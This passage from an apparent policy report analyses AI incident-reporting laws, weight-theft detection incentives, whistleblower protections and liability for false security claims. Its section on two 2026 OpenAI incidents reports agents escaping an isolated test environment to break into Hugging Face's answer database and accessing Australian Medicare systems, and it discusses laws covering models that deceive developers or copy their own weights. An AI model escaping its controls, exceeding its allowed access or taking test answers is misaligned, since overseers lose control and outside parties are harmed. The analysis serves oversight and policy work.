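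CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The rule would probably reach the large AI developers, because information technology is one of the 16 sectors it covers. It would apply to incidents that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality, and a theft of model weights fits that description well. But companies have objected to the proposal's scope and cost, and CISA could still narrow it.

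### When access to weights counts as an incident

California requires reports of "critical safety incidents". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, these include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only when this "results in death or bodily injury". New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law use the same words. Law-firm summaries can mislead by leaving out this condition, as Crowell & Moring's does when it lists unauthorized access to weights among the Illinois incidents.

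If a foreign intelligence service copies a lab's most capable model and the lab finds out a week later, the lab has no duty to report the theft to California, New York or Illinois if nobody has been hurt. Yet each state requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from such theft.

The other three kinds of critical safety incident don't cover a theft of model weights that harms no one. One requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and another requires death or injury from losing control of a model. The last requires no injury, but applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It could cover a model that tricked its developer and copied its own weights, but it would not cover a person who stole them.

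If the spies later used the stolen model to hurt people, the theft would become reportable. But the lab would have to connect the injuries to a copy that it couldn't monitor. A report at that stage would also come too late to protect anyone from the first attack.

New York's original definition was broader than California's. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the bill covered theft of weights, unauthorized access to them and their accidental release, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The act the governor signed in December 2025 still had that definition, according to National Law Review. The legislature then repealed that version and substituted the California wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that this is the final text.

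An injury requirement is a poor way to decide which thefts must be reported, because the most dangerous thieves have good reason to use a stolen model quietly. There is a reasonable case for some threshold, since "unauthorized access" could include an engineer who opens the wrong folder, and a regulator that receives hundreds of such reports may overlook a serious one. New York's first definition already addressed this problem by requiring evidence of increased risk.

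The EU Code requires signatories to report a theft of weights even if it causes no injury. Its glossary, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights" from secure storage by an unauthorized actor or by the model itself. A signatory that discovered a quiet theft would have five days to tell the AI Office. The Code expressly names exfiltration of weights, so a signatory that didn't report it would be breaking a clear promise. It could still object that the AI Act defines a serious incident by actual harm, and the glossary gives the Act's definitions priority where the two conflict.

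### What a report contains

A state report can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

Signatories of the EU Code must provide much more, including the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days.

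The extra detail matters because the cause of a failure is better evidence of how much effort someone made than the failure itself, as in Holmstrom's example of the repairman. The states' short reports don't have to give the cause.

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will release only anonymous totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. This secrecy protects developers from copycat attacks and makes honest reporting less damaging to them, but it also means customers and investors won't learn which developer had an incident.

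### A lab can report only what it notices

Suppose an AI lab that puts little effort into security has a 30 percent chance of a theft each year and would notice 20 percent of thefts. A lab that puts in a lot of effort has a 10 percent chance and would notice 60 percent. Both labs report every theft they notice.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a theft | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of noticing a theft that happens | 20% | 60% |
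| Chance of a reported theft | 6% | 6% |
| Chance of a theft that nobody notices | 24% | 4% |

In a given year, 94 percent of labs of each kind report no breach, so the regulator can't tell which kind a lab is from whether it reports one. Yet the low-effort lab is six times as likely to have had its weights stolen without knowing.

These numbers are illustrative, and the two effects would rarely cancel exactly. In general:

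chance of a report = chance of a theft × chance of noticing it

High effort makes theft less likely but makes a lab more likely to notice it, so the number of reports can rise or fall. In the next table, we change only the chances of noticing and assume the regulator initially considers high and low effort equally likely.

| Low-effort lab notices | High-effort lab notices | Chance of a report with low effort | Chance of a report with high effort | Chance that a lab that reports made a high effort |
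|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | 6% | 6% | 50% |
| 10% | 60% | 3% | 6% | 67% |

The first row matches the earlier worked example, in which a $1.2 billion fine for each detected theft was enough to make high effort worthwhile. In the second row, no fine would be enough, because both labs would pay it equally often. In the third, the careful lab would pay the fine more often, which would make high effort even less attractive.

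Breach reports are still useful because a warning from one lab can help others look for the same intruder, and an investigation may uncover the cause. But it would be a mistake to rank developers by the number of incidents they report.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. *M-Trends 2025*, the annual report from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, gives a median dwell time of 11 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024, down from 416 days in 2011.

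In the same investigations, 57 percent of victims first learned of the intrusion from someone else, such as the police, a security company or the attackers, who had left a ransom note. The median time to discovery was 10 days when victims found the intrusion themselves, 26 when an outside party told them and 5 when the attackers did.

The fall in the median since 2011 is encouraging, but a typical thief of model weights could still go undetected for longer than 11 days. Extortionists lower the median because, unlike spies, they have to announce themselves to be paid. The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, which are probably the longest.

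Attacks by states are a better guide to the hardest cases. Russian intelligence officers got into the American software company SolarWinds by September 2019 and later hid malicious code in its updates, which about 18,000 customers received. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020, about 15 months after the break-in, while investigating the theft of its own testing tools. Many of SolarWinds' customers, including US government agencies, had good security teams that did not detect the operation.

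Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, prepared for possible sabotage of American infrastructure. US agencies said in February 2024 that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. A small power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned of its breach from the FBI, and investigators found that the intruders had been in its network for more than 300 days.

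In 2023 Storm-0558, another Chinese group, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials for at least six weeks. This is the closest case to a theft of model weights, because a key, like weights, can be copied without removing the original. The US State Department noticed the intrusion first, because it had paid for detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. A government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

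These are famous cases, and many state intrusions probably fail or end sooner. Still, the difference between reporting deadlines is small compared with the time an attacker can have before any deadline starts. New York's deadline is 12 days shorter than California's, while the SolarWinds attackers had more than 450 days.

### The incentive not to look

A developer also decides how hard to look for intruders, and a reporting duty can discourage it from looking. Suppose the high-effort lab, with its 10 percent chance of a theft each year, hasn't yet bought the monitoring that would raise its chance of noticing a theft from 20 to 60 percent. Buying it would raise the chance of a report from 2 to 6 percent a year. If each report costs the lab $100 million in lost business and legal fees, the extra reports would cost it $4 million a year on average.

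But monitoring may also catch some thieves before they finish copying. Suppose it does so in half of the cases that the lab would otherwise have missed. The lab then avoids its own $200 million loss in an extra 2 percent of years, which is also worth $4 million a year. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the lab has no financial reason to pay for the monitoring. The rest of society, which would lose $2 billion from a theft, would gain $40 million a year from the monitoring.

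Managers are more likely to keep putting off an expensive logging project that would mostly bring bad news than to decide against monitoring because of such a calculation. The example also omits other reasons developers have to look for intrusions, such as protecting other secrets and finding dishonest staff.

A developer that does notice a theft may prefer to say nothing. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report. If news of the theft would cost it $100 million, the fine alone won't persuade it to report. The chance that an employee might disclose the theft is a better deterrent, because a concealed breach usually looks worse than a reported one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but New York's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

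### Safe harbors

One remedy is to make reporting less risky for companies that do it promptly. CIRCIA generally bars governments from basing enforcement on information they obtained solely from a company's report. Similarly, in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, although accidents and crimes don't qualify.

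A safe harbor for breach reports may also protect a developer whose carelessness caused the theft. A regulator can limit this by agreeing not to use the report as evidence, while remaining free to punish weak security that an audit found independently. Late reports should lose the protection, since otherwise a developer could wait to see whether the theft became public before reporting it.

Safe harbors encourage developers to report breaches they already know about. They do much less to encourage monitoring, because developers protected from fines must still pay analysts to look for intrusions.

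### Requiring developers to look

A regulator can instead require a minimum level of detection. If both labs in the example had to have a 60 percent chance of noticing a theft, the low-effort lab would report a theft in 18 percent of years and the high-effort lab in 6 percent. Reports would again be evidence of low effort. Leaving aside the cost of the extra monitoring, a fine of $500 million ($60 million ÷ 12 percent) would make high effort worthwhile.

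According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU Code requires signatories to track media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. This should work well for harm that a model causes in public, but it is much less likely to reveal a secret theft, which seldom appears in the news. To detect theft, a rule would have to cover the developer's own network, for instance by requiring a record of every access to the weights and an alarm on large outgoing transfers. Such records are useful only if an intruder can't alter them.

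Outsiders can also catch what a developer misses. All three state laws let members of the public report incidents, and CIRCIA would give CISA the power to subpoena companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). CISA's updated voluntary reporting form uses standard terms for attackers' techniques so that analysts can connect incidents at different companies.

The states may struggle to use what they receive. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that a single science adviser reviews the risk assessments that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services.

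### Auditing detection

A regulator that requires developers to detect thefts needs a way to test whether they can. It could have a red team stage ten thefts of dummy data over a year and count how many the defenders notice. If a low-effort lab notices two on average and a high-effort lab notices six, then with a pass mark of four, about 95 percent of high-effort labs and about 12 percent of low-effort ones would pass.

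That is far more informative than waiting for reports. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that real thieves are no harder to notice than the testers, but state attackers are probably harder to notice.

From 2028, annual audits in Illinois could cover detection, because a large developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents. But a theft that injures nobody doesn't count as a critical safety incident. To check whether the developer would notice such a theft, an auditor would have to rely on the separate duty to describe how it secures unreleased weights. A developer could make this check easier by including detection in that part of its framework. An amendment removing the injury condition would require the framework to cover how the developer identifies these thefts.

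### Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents

Two incidents in 2026 show how these duties and delays work in practice. In both, a developer's AI agents broke into someone else's systems, and nobody stole model weights from the developer.

The first began when OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of its models, including an unreleased one, with their usual safeguards removed. According to Transformer, the models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face that held answers to the test.

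| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | The agents attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's later technical report |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 20 | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |

The agents were running on systems that OpenAI controlled, yet OpenAI identified them four days after the victim had gone public and a week after the attack ended. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI was not effectively watching what those agents did outside its network. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would miss a theft of its model weights, because it may watch the servers that hold them much more closely than a test environment. But a thief would also have to send data out of the network, so a company that missed the agents' outgoing activity has some reason to check whether it would notice a theft.

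Mackenzie Arnold, a commentator whom Transformer quotes, wrote that the incident "(seemingly)" wouldn't be reportable under any of the three state reporting laws. He is probably right, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below the laws' $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The best argument that it was reportable is that the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. The laws exclude deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, which isn't quite the same. Even then, a regulator would also have to show that the behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

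The second incident took much longer to emerge. On 18 June OpenAI's agents gained access to systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The report came on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI knew about the access in August, at least ten days before the report, so it would have missed a 72-hour deadline if the access had counted as an incident. Whether it would also have missed California's 15-day deadline depends on when in August it found out.

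Reuters reported in November that OpenAI and other AI companies had often disclosed break-ins by their agents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI that month, counts 80 known incidents at the company. Like a count of thefts, that total is hard to interpret because it depends on how carefully anyone looked as well as how often the agents misbehaved.

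On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents of this kind. The company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. This threshold is lower than any set by the state laws, and it might have led OpenAI to disclose the Medicare access in August. It would also be a change for OpenAI, which did not publicly disclose a 2023 breach of its internal messages. But the promise is voluntary, and it can't speed up the disclosure of incidents that OpenAI hasn't noticed.

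Regulators could learn more from such disclosures if each one stated when the incident began, when the developer noticed it and who noticed it first. The two dates give the dwell time (how long the developer took to notice the incident), which it can reduce only by monitoring more closely. If outsiders keep noticing incidents first, the regulator has good reason to audit the developer's monitoring, even if the developer's reports arrive promptly.

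## Whistleblowers and the 2023 OpenAI breach

A company writes its own breach reports, but its employees may know about breaches it kept secret and security work it chose not to do. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses this information to someone who might act on it. The public learned of a 2023 breach at OpenAI from insiders, more than a year after it happened.

### What the intruder took

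The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reprints the New York Times report that revealed the breach in July 2024. Two anonymous sources told the Times that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Reuters later reported, in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, that the details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

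OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI told TechRepublic that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

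The first reason explains why customers needed no warning. The second is weaker, because a private individual can sell what he steals, and the FBI was better able than OpenAI to find out who he was.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He argued that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights or important research secrets.

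The New York Times reports that Aschenbrenner sent the memo to the board after the breach. He says he wrote it a few weeks before the breach and showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, then shared it with board members afterward. If he is right, the memo warned about security before the breach happened. The breach only partly supports that warning, because the hacker didn't reach the model weights.

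OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, and Woo and Palazzolo reported at the time that the company accused him of leaking information. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarizes the account he gave in a podcast that June. He said the human resources department had formally warned him for taking the memo to the board. According to Futurism, he also said the department had called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive".

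The immediate cause of Aschenbrenner's dismissal was a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that the timeline was already public. He also said OpenAI told him he was fired, instead of warned again, because of the security memo.

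OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated Leopold Aschenbrenner's concerns but that "this did not lead to his separation". Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the company's personnel records. Still, an employee who knew only that a colleague had sent the board a security memo and later lost his job might well keep quiet.

### Whether OpenAI would have to report the breach today

Probably no law now in force would clearly have required OpenAI to report this breach. The hacker didn't touch model weights and nobody was injured, so the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois wouldn't cover it. Most American data-breach laws cover particular kinds of personal information, such as Social Security numbers, not research secrets.

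The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is the most likely to apply. The AI Office could argue that the theft of GPT-4's design details was a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could reply that the hacker never reached the model or the systems that held it.

A listed company would also have to decide whether such a theft mattered to investors, and the pending federal rule for critical infrastructure might cover the theft.

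### Why a company might stay silent

A company that announces a breach may lose customers and worry investors. It may also attract other hackers, who learn that someone has already got in. If the company says nothing and the news leaks, it looks dishonest as well as careless, and it may face lawsuits over earlier statements about its security. A prompt announcement lets other developers look for the same intruder, but most of that benefit goes to competitors.

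Suppose that announcing a breach would cost a lab $100 million, while being caught hiding it would cost $250 million. Silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of a leak is above 40 percent. If *n* people know about the breach and each has a chance *q* of revealing it, independently of the others, then:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| People who know | Chance of a leak if *q* is 0.1% | Chance of a leak if *q* is 0.2% |
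|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 18% |
| 500 | 39% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 86% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest two ways to discourage concealment. A regulator could require developers to tell their staff about breaches, which raises *n*, or protect employees who come forward, which raises *q*.

Neither would help much if being caught harms a company no more than announcing the breach would, because the company would then never be worse off for staying silent. OpenAI told its whole staff about the 2023 breach, but the news took about 15 months to become public, and the company kept growing afterwards.

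An intruder may also reveal a breach. In late October 2026, the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records.

### What employees can see

Employees can see some of a developer's security effort directly. They know whether managers approved a request for more monitoring and how many engineers work on security.

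According to Reuters, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure, a staffing change that no penetration test could have measured. Three people familiar with the company also told Reuters that it had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test models. OpenAI said it now reviews them regularly.

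DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a September 2026 New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees warned that OpenAI wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said the company added no new security measures.

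The New York Times saw the emails, which makes this account stronger than one based on memory alone. OpenAI said it took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. The emails are good evidence that managers chose speed over monitoring in this case, but weaker evidence about how well OpenAI protects its model weights.

Other accounts are harder to use. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", which is an informed opinion but not one an inspector could check. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. His criticism was mainly about safety culture, not theft.

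These accounts all concern OpenAI, but that doesn't show that its rivals are more secure, because the rivals' employees may have been less willing to talk to reporters.

### Where an employee can take a concern

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous internal line | The company can fix a flaw quickly without revealing it | The people who neglected the problem may control the response |
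| Protected report to an authority | An official can compare it with the company's claims | The authority may lack the skill or power to investigate |
| Public disclosure | The company can't easily ignore it | Attackers can read it, and legal protection is usually weakest |

An internal reporting line is the best place to start if managers don't know about a flaw and would want to fix it. It is much less useful if they already know and have decided not to act, which the two OpenAI employees believed was the case.

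It also matters who receives the reports. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the policy's reporting channels run through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting process and to share the reports with directors at least quarterly. Even directors who aren't experts can ask why a request for monitoring has gone unanswered for six months.

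The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can stay anonymous, write in any official EU language and answer officials' follow-up questions. Follow-up questions matter because a first message rarely contains everything an investigator needs.

### Legal protection

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's duties for frontier developers | In force |
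| New York labor law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a violation through their work | Violations of the AI Act | Has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
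| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to deal with a serious danger | Pending in Congress |

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticize California for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. That is a fair criticism of SB 53's first ground for protected disclosures, but the second, which covers violations of the law, may be more useful for security. It covers employees who report that a large developer has broken the promises about protecting weights in its own framework, though they will have little to report if the developer promises very little.

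SB 53 also excludes many people who might notice weak security, such as an accountant who sees managers cut the security budget. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only when they report a suspected violation of law.

Disputes over dismissals like Aschenbrenner's often depend on who has the burden of proof. Under SB 53, which didn't exist in 2023, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. Had the law applied, Aschenbrenner would first have had to show that it protected his memo. If OpenAI did tell him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, it might then have struggled to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

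The federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), fits his case better because it would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability". The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that this covers lapses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology, which is almost exactly what the memo described. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says the employee wouldn't have to prove that the company broke a law. Unlike the False Claims Act, the bill offers no rewards.

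Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. His bill was still pending in early November and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse when the session ends unless Congress acts first.

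Federal law could also weaken employees' existing protection. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft bill Anthropic circulated that would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Without those duties, California employees would have far fewer violations to report.

### The Twitter complaint

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, ran security at Twitter from late 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. News organizations published it in August, and he testified to the Senate in September.

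Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's 500,000 servers ran outdated or otherwise noncompliant software and that about half of its staff had access to sensitive live systems. He also said that more than 30 percent of employees' computers had security updates turned off, and that executives had misled the board and regulators. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies and lacked context.

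An inspector could have checked the figures about servers and computers without trusting either side. The claim that executives deliberately misled the board was much harder to test because it depended on what they knew and intended. As head of security, the whistleblower could also see the whole company, while most whistleblowers see only their own team.

Two cases make his concerns about weak internal controls more plausible, but they don't confirm his numbers. In 2020 hackers, including a Florida teenager, tricked Twitter employees and took over famous accounts. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia.

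Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, cited Zatko's complaint in court. He completed the purchase in October without a trial, so the court never decided whether Zatko was right. The complaint was a very useful guide to what regulators should inspect, but it couldn't replace an inspection.

### How much weight to give an insider

An employee may see a weakness without seeing the defenses around it. Some OpenAI staff worried that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work elsewhere and that the shared code did not include model weights. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron got into that shared code through employees' ChatGPT accounts. This supports the staff's worry about the code but doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about the weights.

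Whistleblowers may also have a grudge. Zatko and Aschenbrenner both went public after losing their jobs. A grudge is a good reason to check a claim, but not to ignore it. Suppose that in a given year insiders complain about security at 30 percent of careless labs and 10 percent of careful ones. If a regulator considers a lab equally likely to be either kind, a complaint raises the chance that it is careless from 50 to 75 percent. A year without complaints lowers that chance only to 44 percent, so it is weak evidence that the lab is careful.

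Confidentiality agreements can make silence even less informative. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Developers still have good reasons to keep secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material on behalf of China. A law can account for this by overriding confidentiality agreements only for reports to certain officials, who can receive the details without publishing them.

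Public disclosure carries a greater risk of helping attackers, especially if it identifies a flaw the company hasn't fixed. But whistleblowers can often provide evidence of a company's security efforts without revealing such details. For example, the date on which a manager refused to pay for more monitoring is useful to a regulator but would hardly help an attacker, particularly if the company has since installed the monitoring.

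## Legal liability for false security claims

A whistleblower's evidence can damage a company most when it contradicts something the company told customers, investors or the government. Several American laws penalize false statements about security, even where no law requires good security.

### Punishing the claim instead of the weakness

A developer with weak defenses can be penalized under a law that requires security effort, but a law against false statements penalizes it only if it describes those defenses as strong. False statements are easier for a regulator to judge because it can compare them with the developer's records without deciding how much security is enough.

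The lab in the earlier examples saves $60 million a year by making a low effort on security. Suppose it earns an extra $30 million by telling customers that its model weights are safe from criminal groups, and that a false claim has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. Any penalty above $300 million makes lying unprofitable. But the lab would then drop the claim rather than do the security work, because the work would cost $60 million and the claim brings in only $30 million.

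If the claim were worth $80 million, the lab would do the work, provided that the penalty for lying was above $600 million. In general, liability produces effort only when both of these hold:

- value of the claim > net saving from low effort
- penalty × chance of exposure > net saving from low effort

Liability for false security claims makes the claims more believable but may also make them rarer. It increases security effort most when a contract or law requires developers to make such claims.

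### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to stop suppliers cheating the Union Army, lets the federal government recover money it paid because of a falsehood. In a typical case, the government must prove four things:

- **A claim for payment.** The company asked for federal money or caused someone else to. An invoice counts, but a blog post doesn't.
- **Falsity.** An invoice for real work can be false if the company misrepresented its compliance with a contract's security terms, or lied to win the contract.
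- **Knowledge.** The company knew the truth, deliberately avoided learning it or recklessly disregarded it. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud, but an honest mistake isn't enough.
- **Materiality.** The falsehood could have influenced the decision to pay. The Supreme Court called this test "demanding" in 2016 and said that if the government keeps paying after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation didn't matter.

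The knowledge test is useful for security because a company can't escape liability by refusing to look at its own systems.

A company that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 (as of 2025) for each false claim. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf, and they usually receive 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. Employees can therefore profit from speaking up under this law, whereas whistleblower protections only limit what they lose by doing so.

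### Cybersecurity settlements

The Justice Department began a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021. It targets companies that knowingly sell deficient security products, misrepresent their security practices or fail to report breaches as required.

| Defendant | Year | Settlement | Main allegation | Insider's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security terms in federal contracts | $2.61 million (29%) |
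| Penn State | 2024 | $1.25 million | Lacked required controls under 15 defense and NASA contracts | $250,000 (20%) |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a noncompliant internal system for work on 29 defense contracts | $1.5 million (18%) |
| Illumina | 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies gene-sequencing systems with vulnerable software | $1.9 million (19%) |
| Georgia Tech | 2025 | $875,000 | Lacked basic protection in a lab and submitted a false security score | $201,250 (23%) |

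Insiders started all five cases, and none of the settlements depended on a breach. *Government Contractors Face Rising Risk* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2025) draws the same lesson from the Georgia Tech case. The government can use this law while the secrets are still safe, which is an important advantage over fines for theft.

The Georgia Tech allegations are the most instructive for an auditor. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, a lab doing sensitive cyber-defense research ran no antivirus software on its computers and networks until December 2021. A year earlier, the university had given the Defense Department a security score of 98 out of 110 for the whole campus. The government alleged that the campus had no single computer system to score and that the figure described a "fictitious" environment. Two former members of the university's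 security team knew this and sued. Anyone else could have discovered it by asking which machines the score covered.

In the Illumina case, the government alleged that the company had underfunded its product security team, according to SC World's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*. TechNadu reported that the insider had been a director responsible for products already on the market, and that the suit also accused Illumina of falsely claiming to meet ISO and NIST standards. Illumina denied the accusations and said it had settled to avoid expense and uncertainty.

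The other settlements also leave the facts undecided. Brian Markus, formerly Aerojet's senior director of cybersecurity, settled with the company on the second day of trial, and the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million* states that no court determined liability. A settlement is still better evidence than an unsupported complaint, because a company with a strong defense has less reason to pay, but even an innocent company might settle because a long lawsuit can cost more than $9 million.

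Markus's case took about seven years, and the Georgia Tech case just over three. The $875,000 Georgia Tech settlement was far below what observers had expected, according to the Health Care Compliance Association's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025). The two insiders shared $201,250 of it. An engineer at an AI lab who stood to lose millions of dollars in shares would need a much larger reward to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

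### When an AI lab would be exposed

AI labs face liability under the False Claims Act mainly through government contracts. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. If a lab won a contract of that size by lying about a required security protection, and a court counted everything the government had paid as its loss, the Act's triple damages could reach $600 million.

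In practice, the deterrent is probably much weaker. None of the five settlements reached $10 million, and a court may subtract the value of the work the government received from the damages. Some AI contracts are also very small. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and damages of three times that price would not deter a company. The penalties for each false claim would still apply, but a contract with few invoices would produce few penalties.

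A contract that requires a lab to protect the government's own data may not cover model weights, which belong to the lab. An agency that wants to use this law to protect weights needs to write specific protections for them into the contract and make payment conditional on those protections. It also needs to object when it learns of a violation, because if it keeps paying, it will be harder to prove that the violation was material.

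### SEC v. SolarWinds

Securities law covers statements that could mislead investors, so it can apply to public claims unrelated to government contracts. In October 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. Russian intelligence officers had earlier corrupted the company's software updates. A federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case in July 2024.

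| What the SEC challenged | The judge's ruling |
|---|---|
| A security statement on the company's website | Kept the fraud claims, pointing to what it said about passwords and access controls |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts praising the company's commitment to security | Dismissed, because they were too general for an investor to rely on |
| Warnings about cyberattacks in SEC filings | Dismissed, because they disclosed the risk adequately |
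| The company's first filing about the attack | Dismissed, because the company was still investigating and had disclosed the attack's severity |
| The company's internal accounting controls | Dismissed, because those rules cover financial accounting, not network security |

SolarWinds told customers in its website statement that it enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. Internal documents described widespread failures to do either. The judge held that investors could rely on the statement too, because anyone could read it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's published safety policy could mislead investors even if the company wrote it for regulators or researchers.

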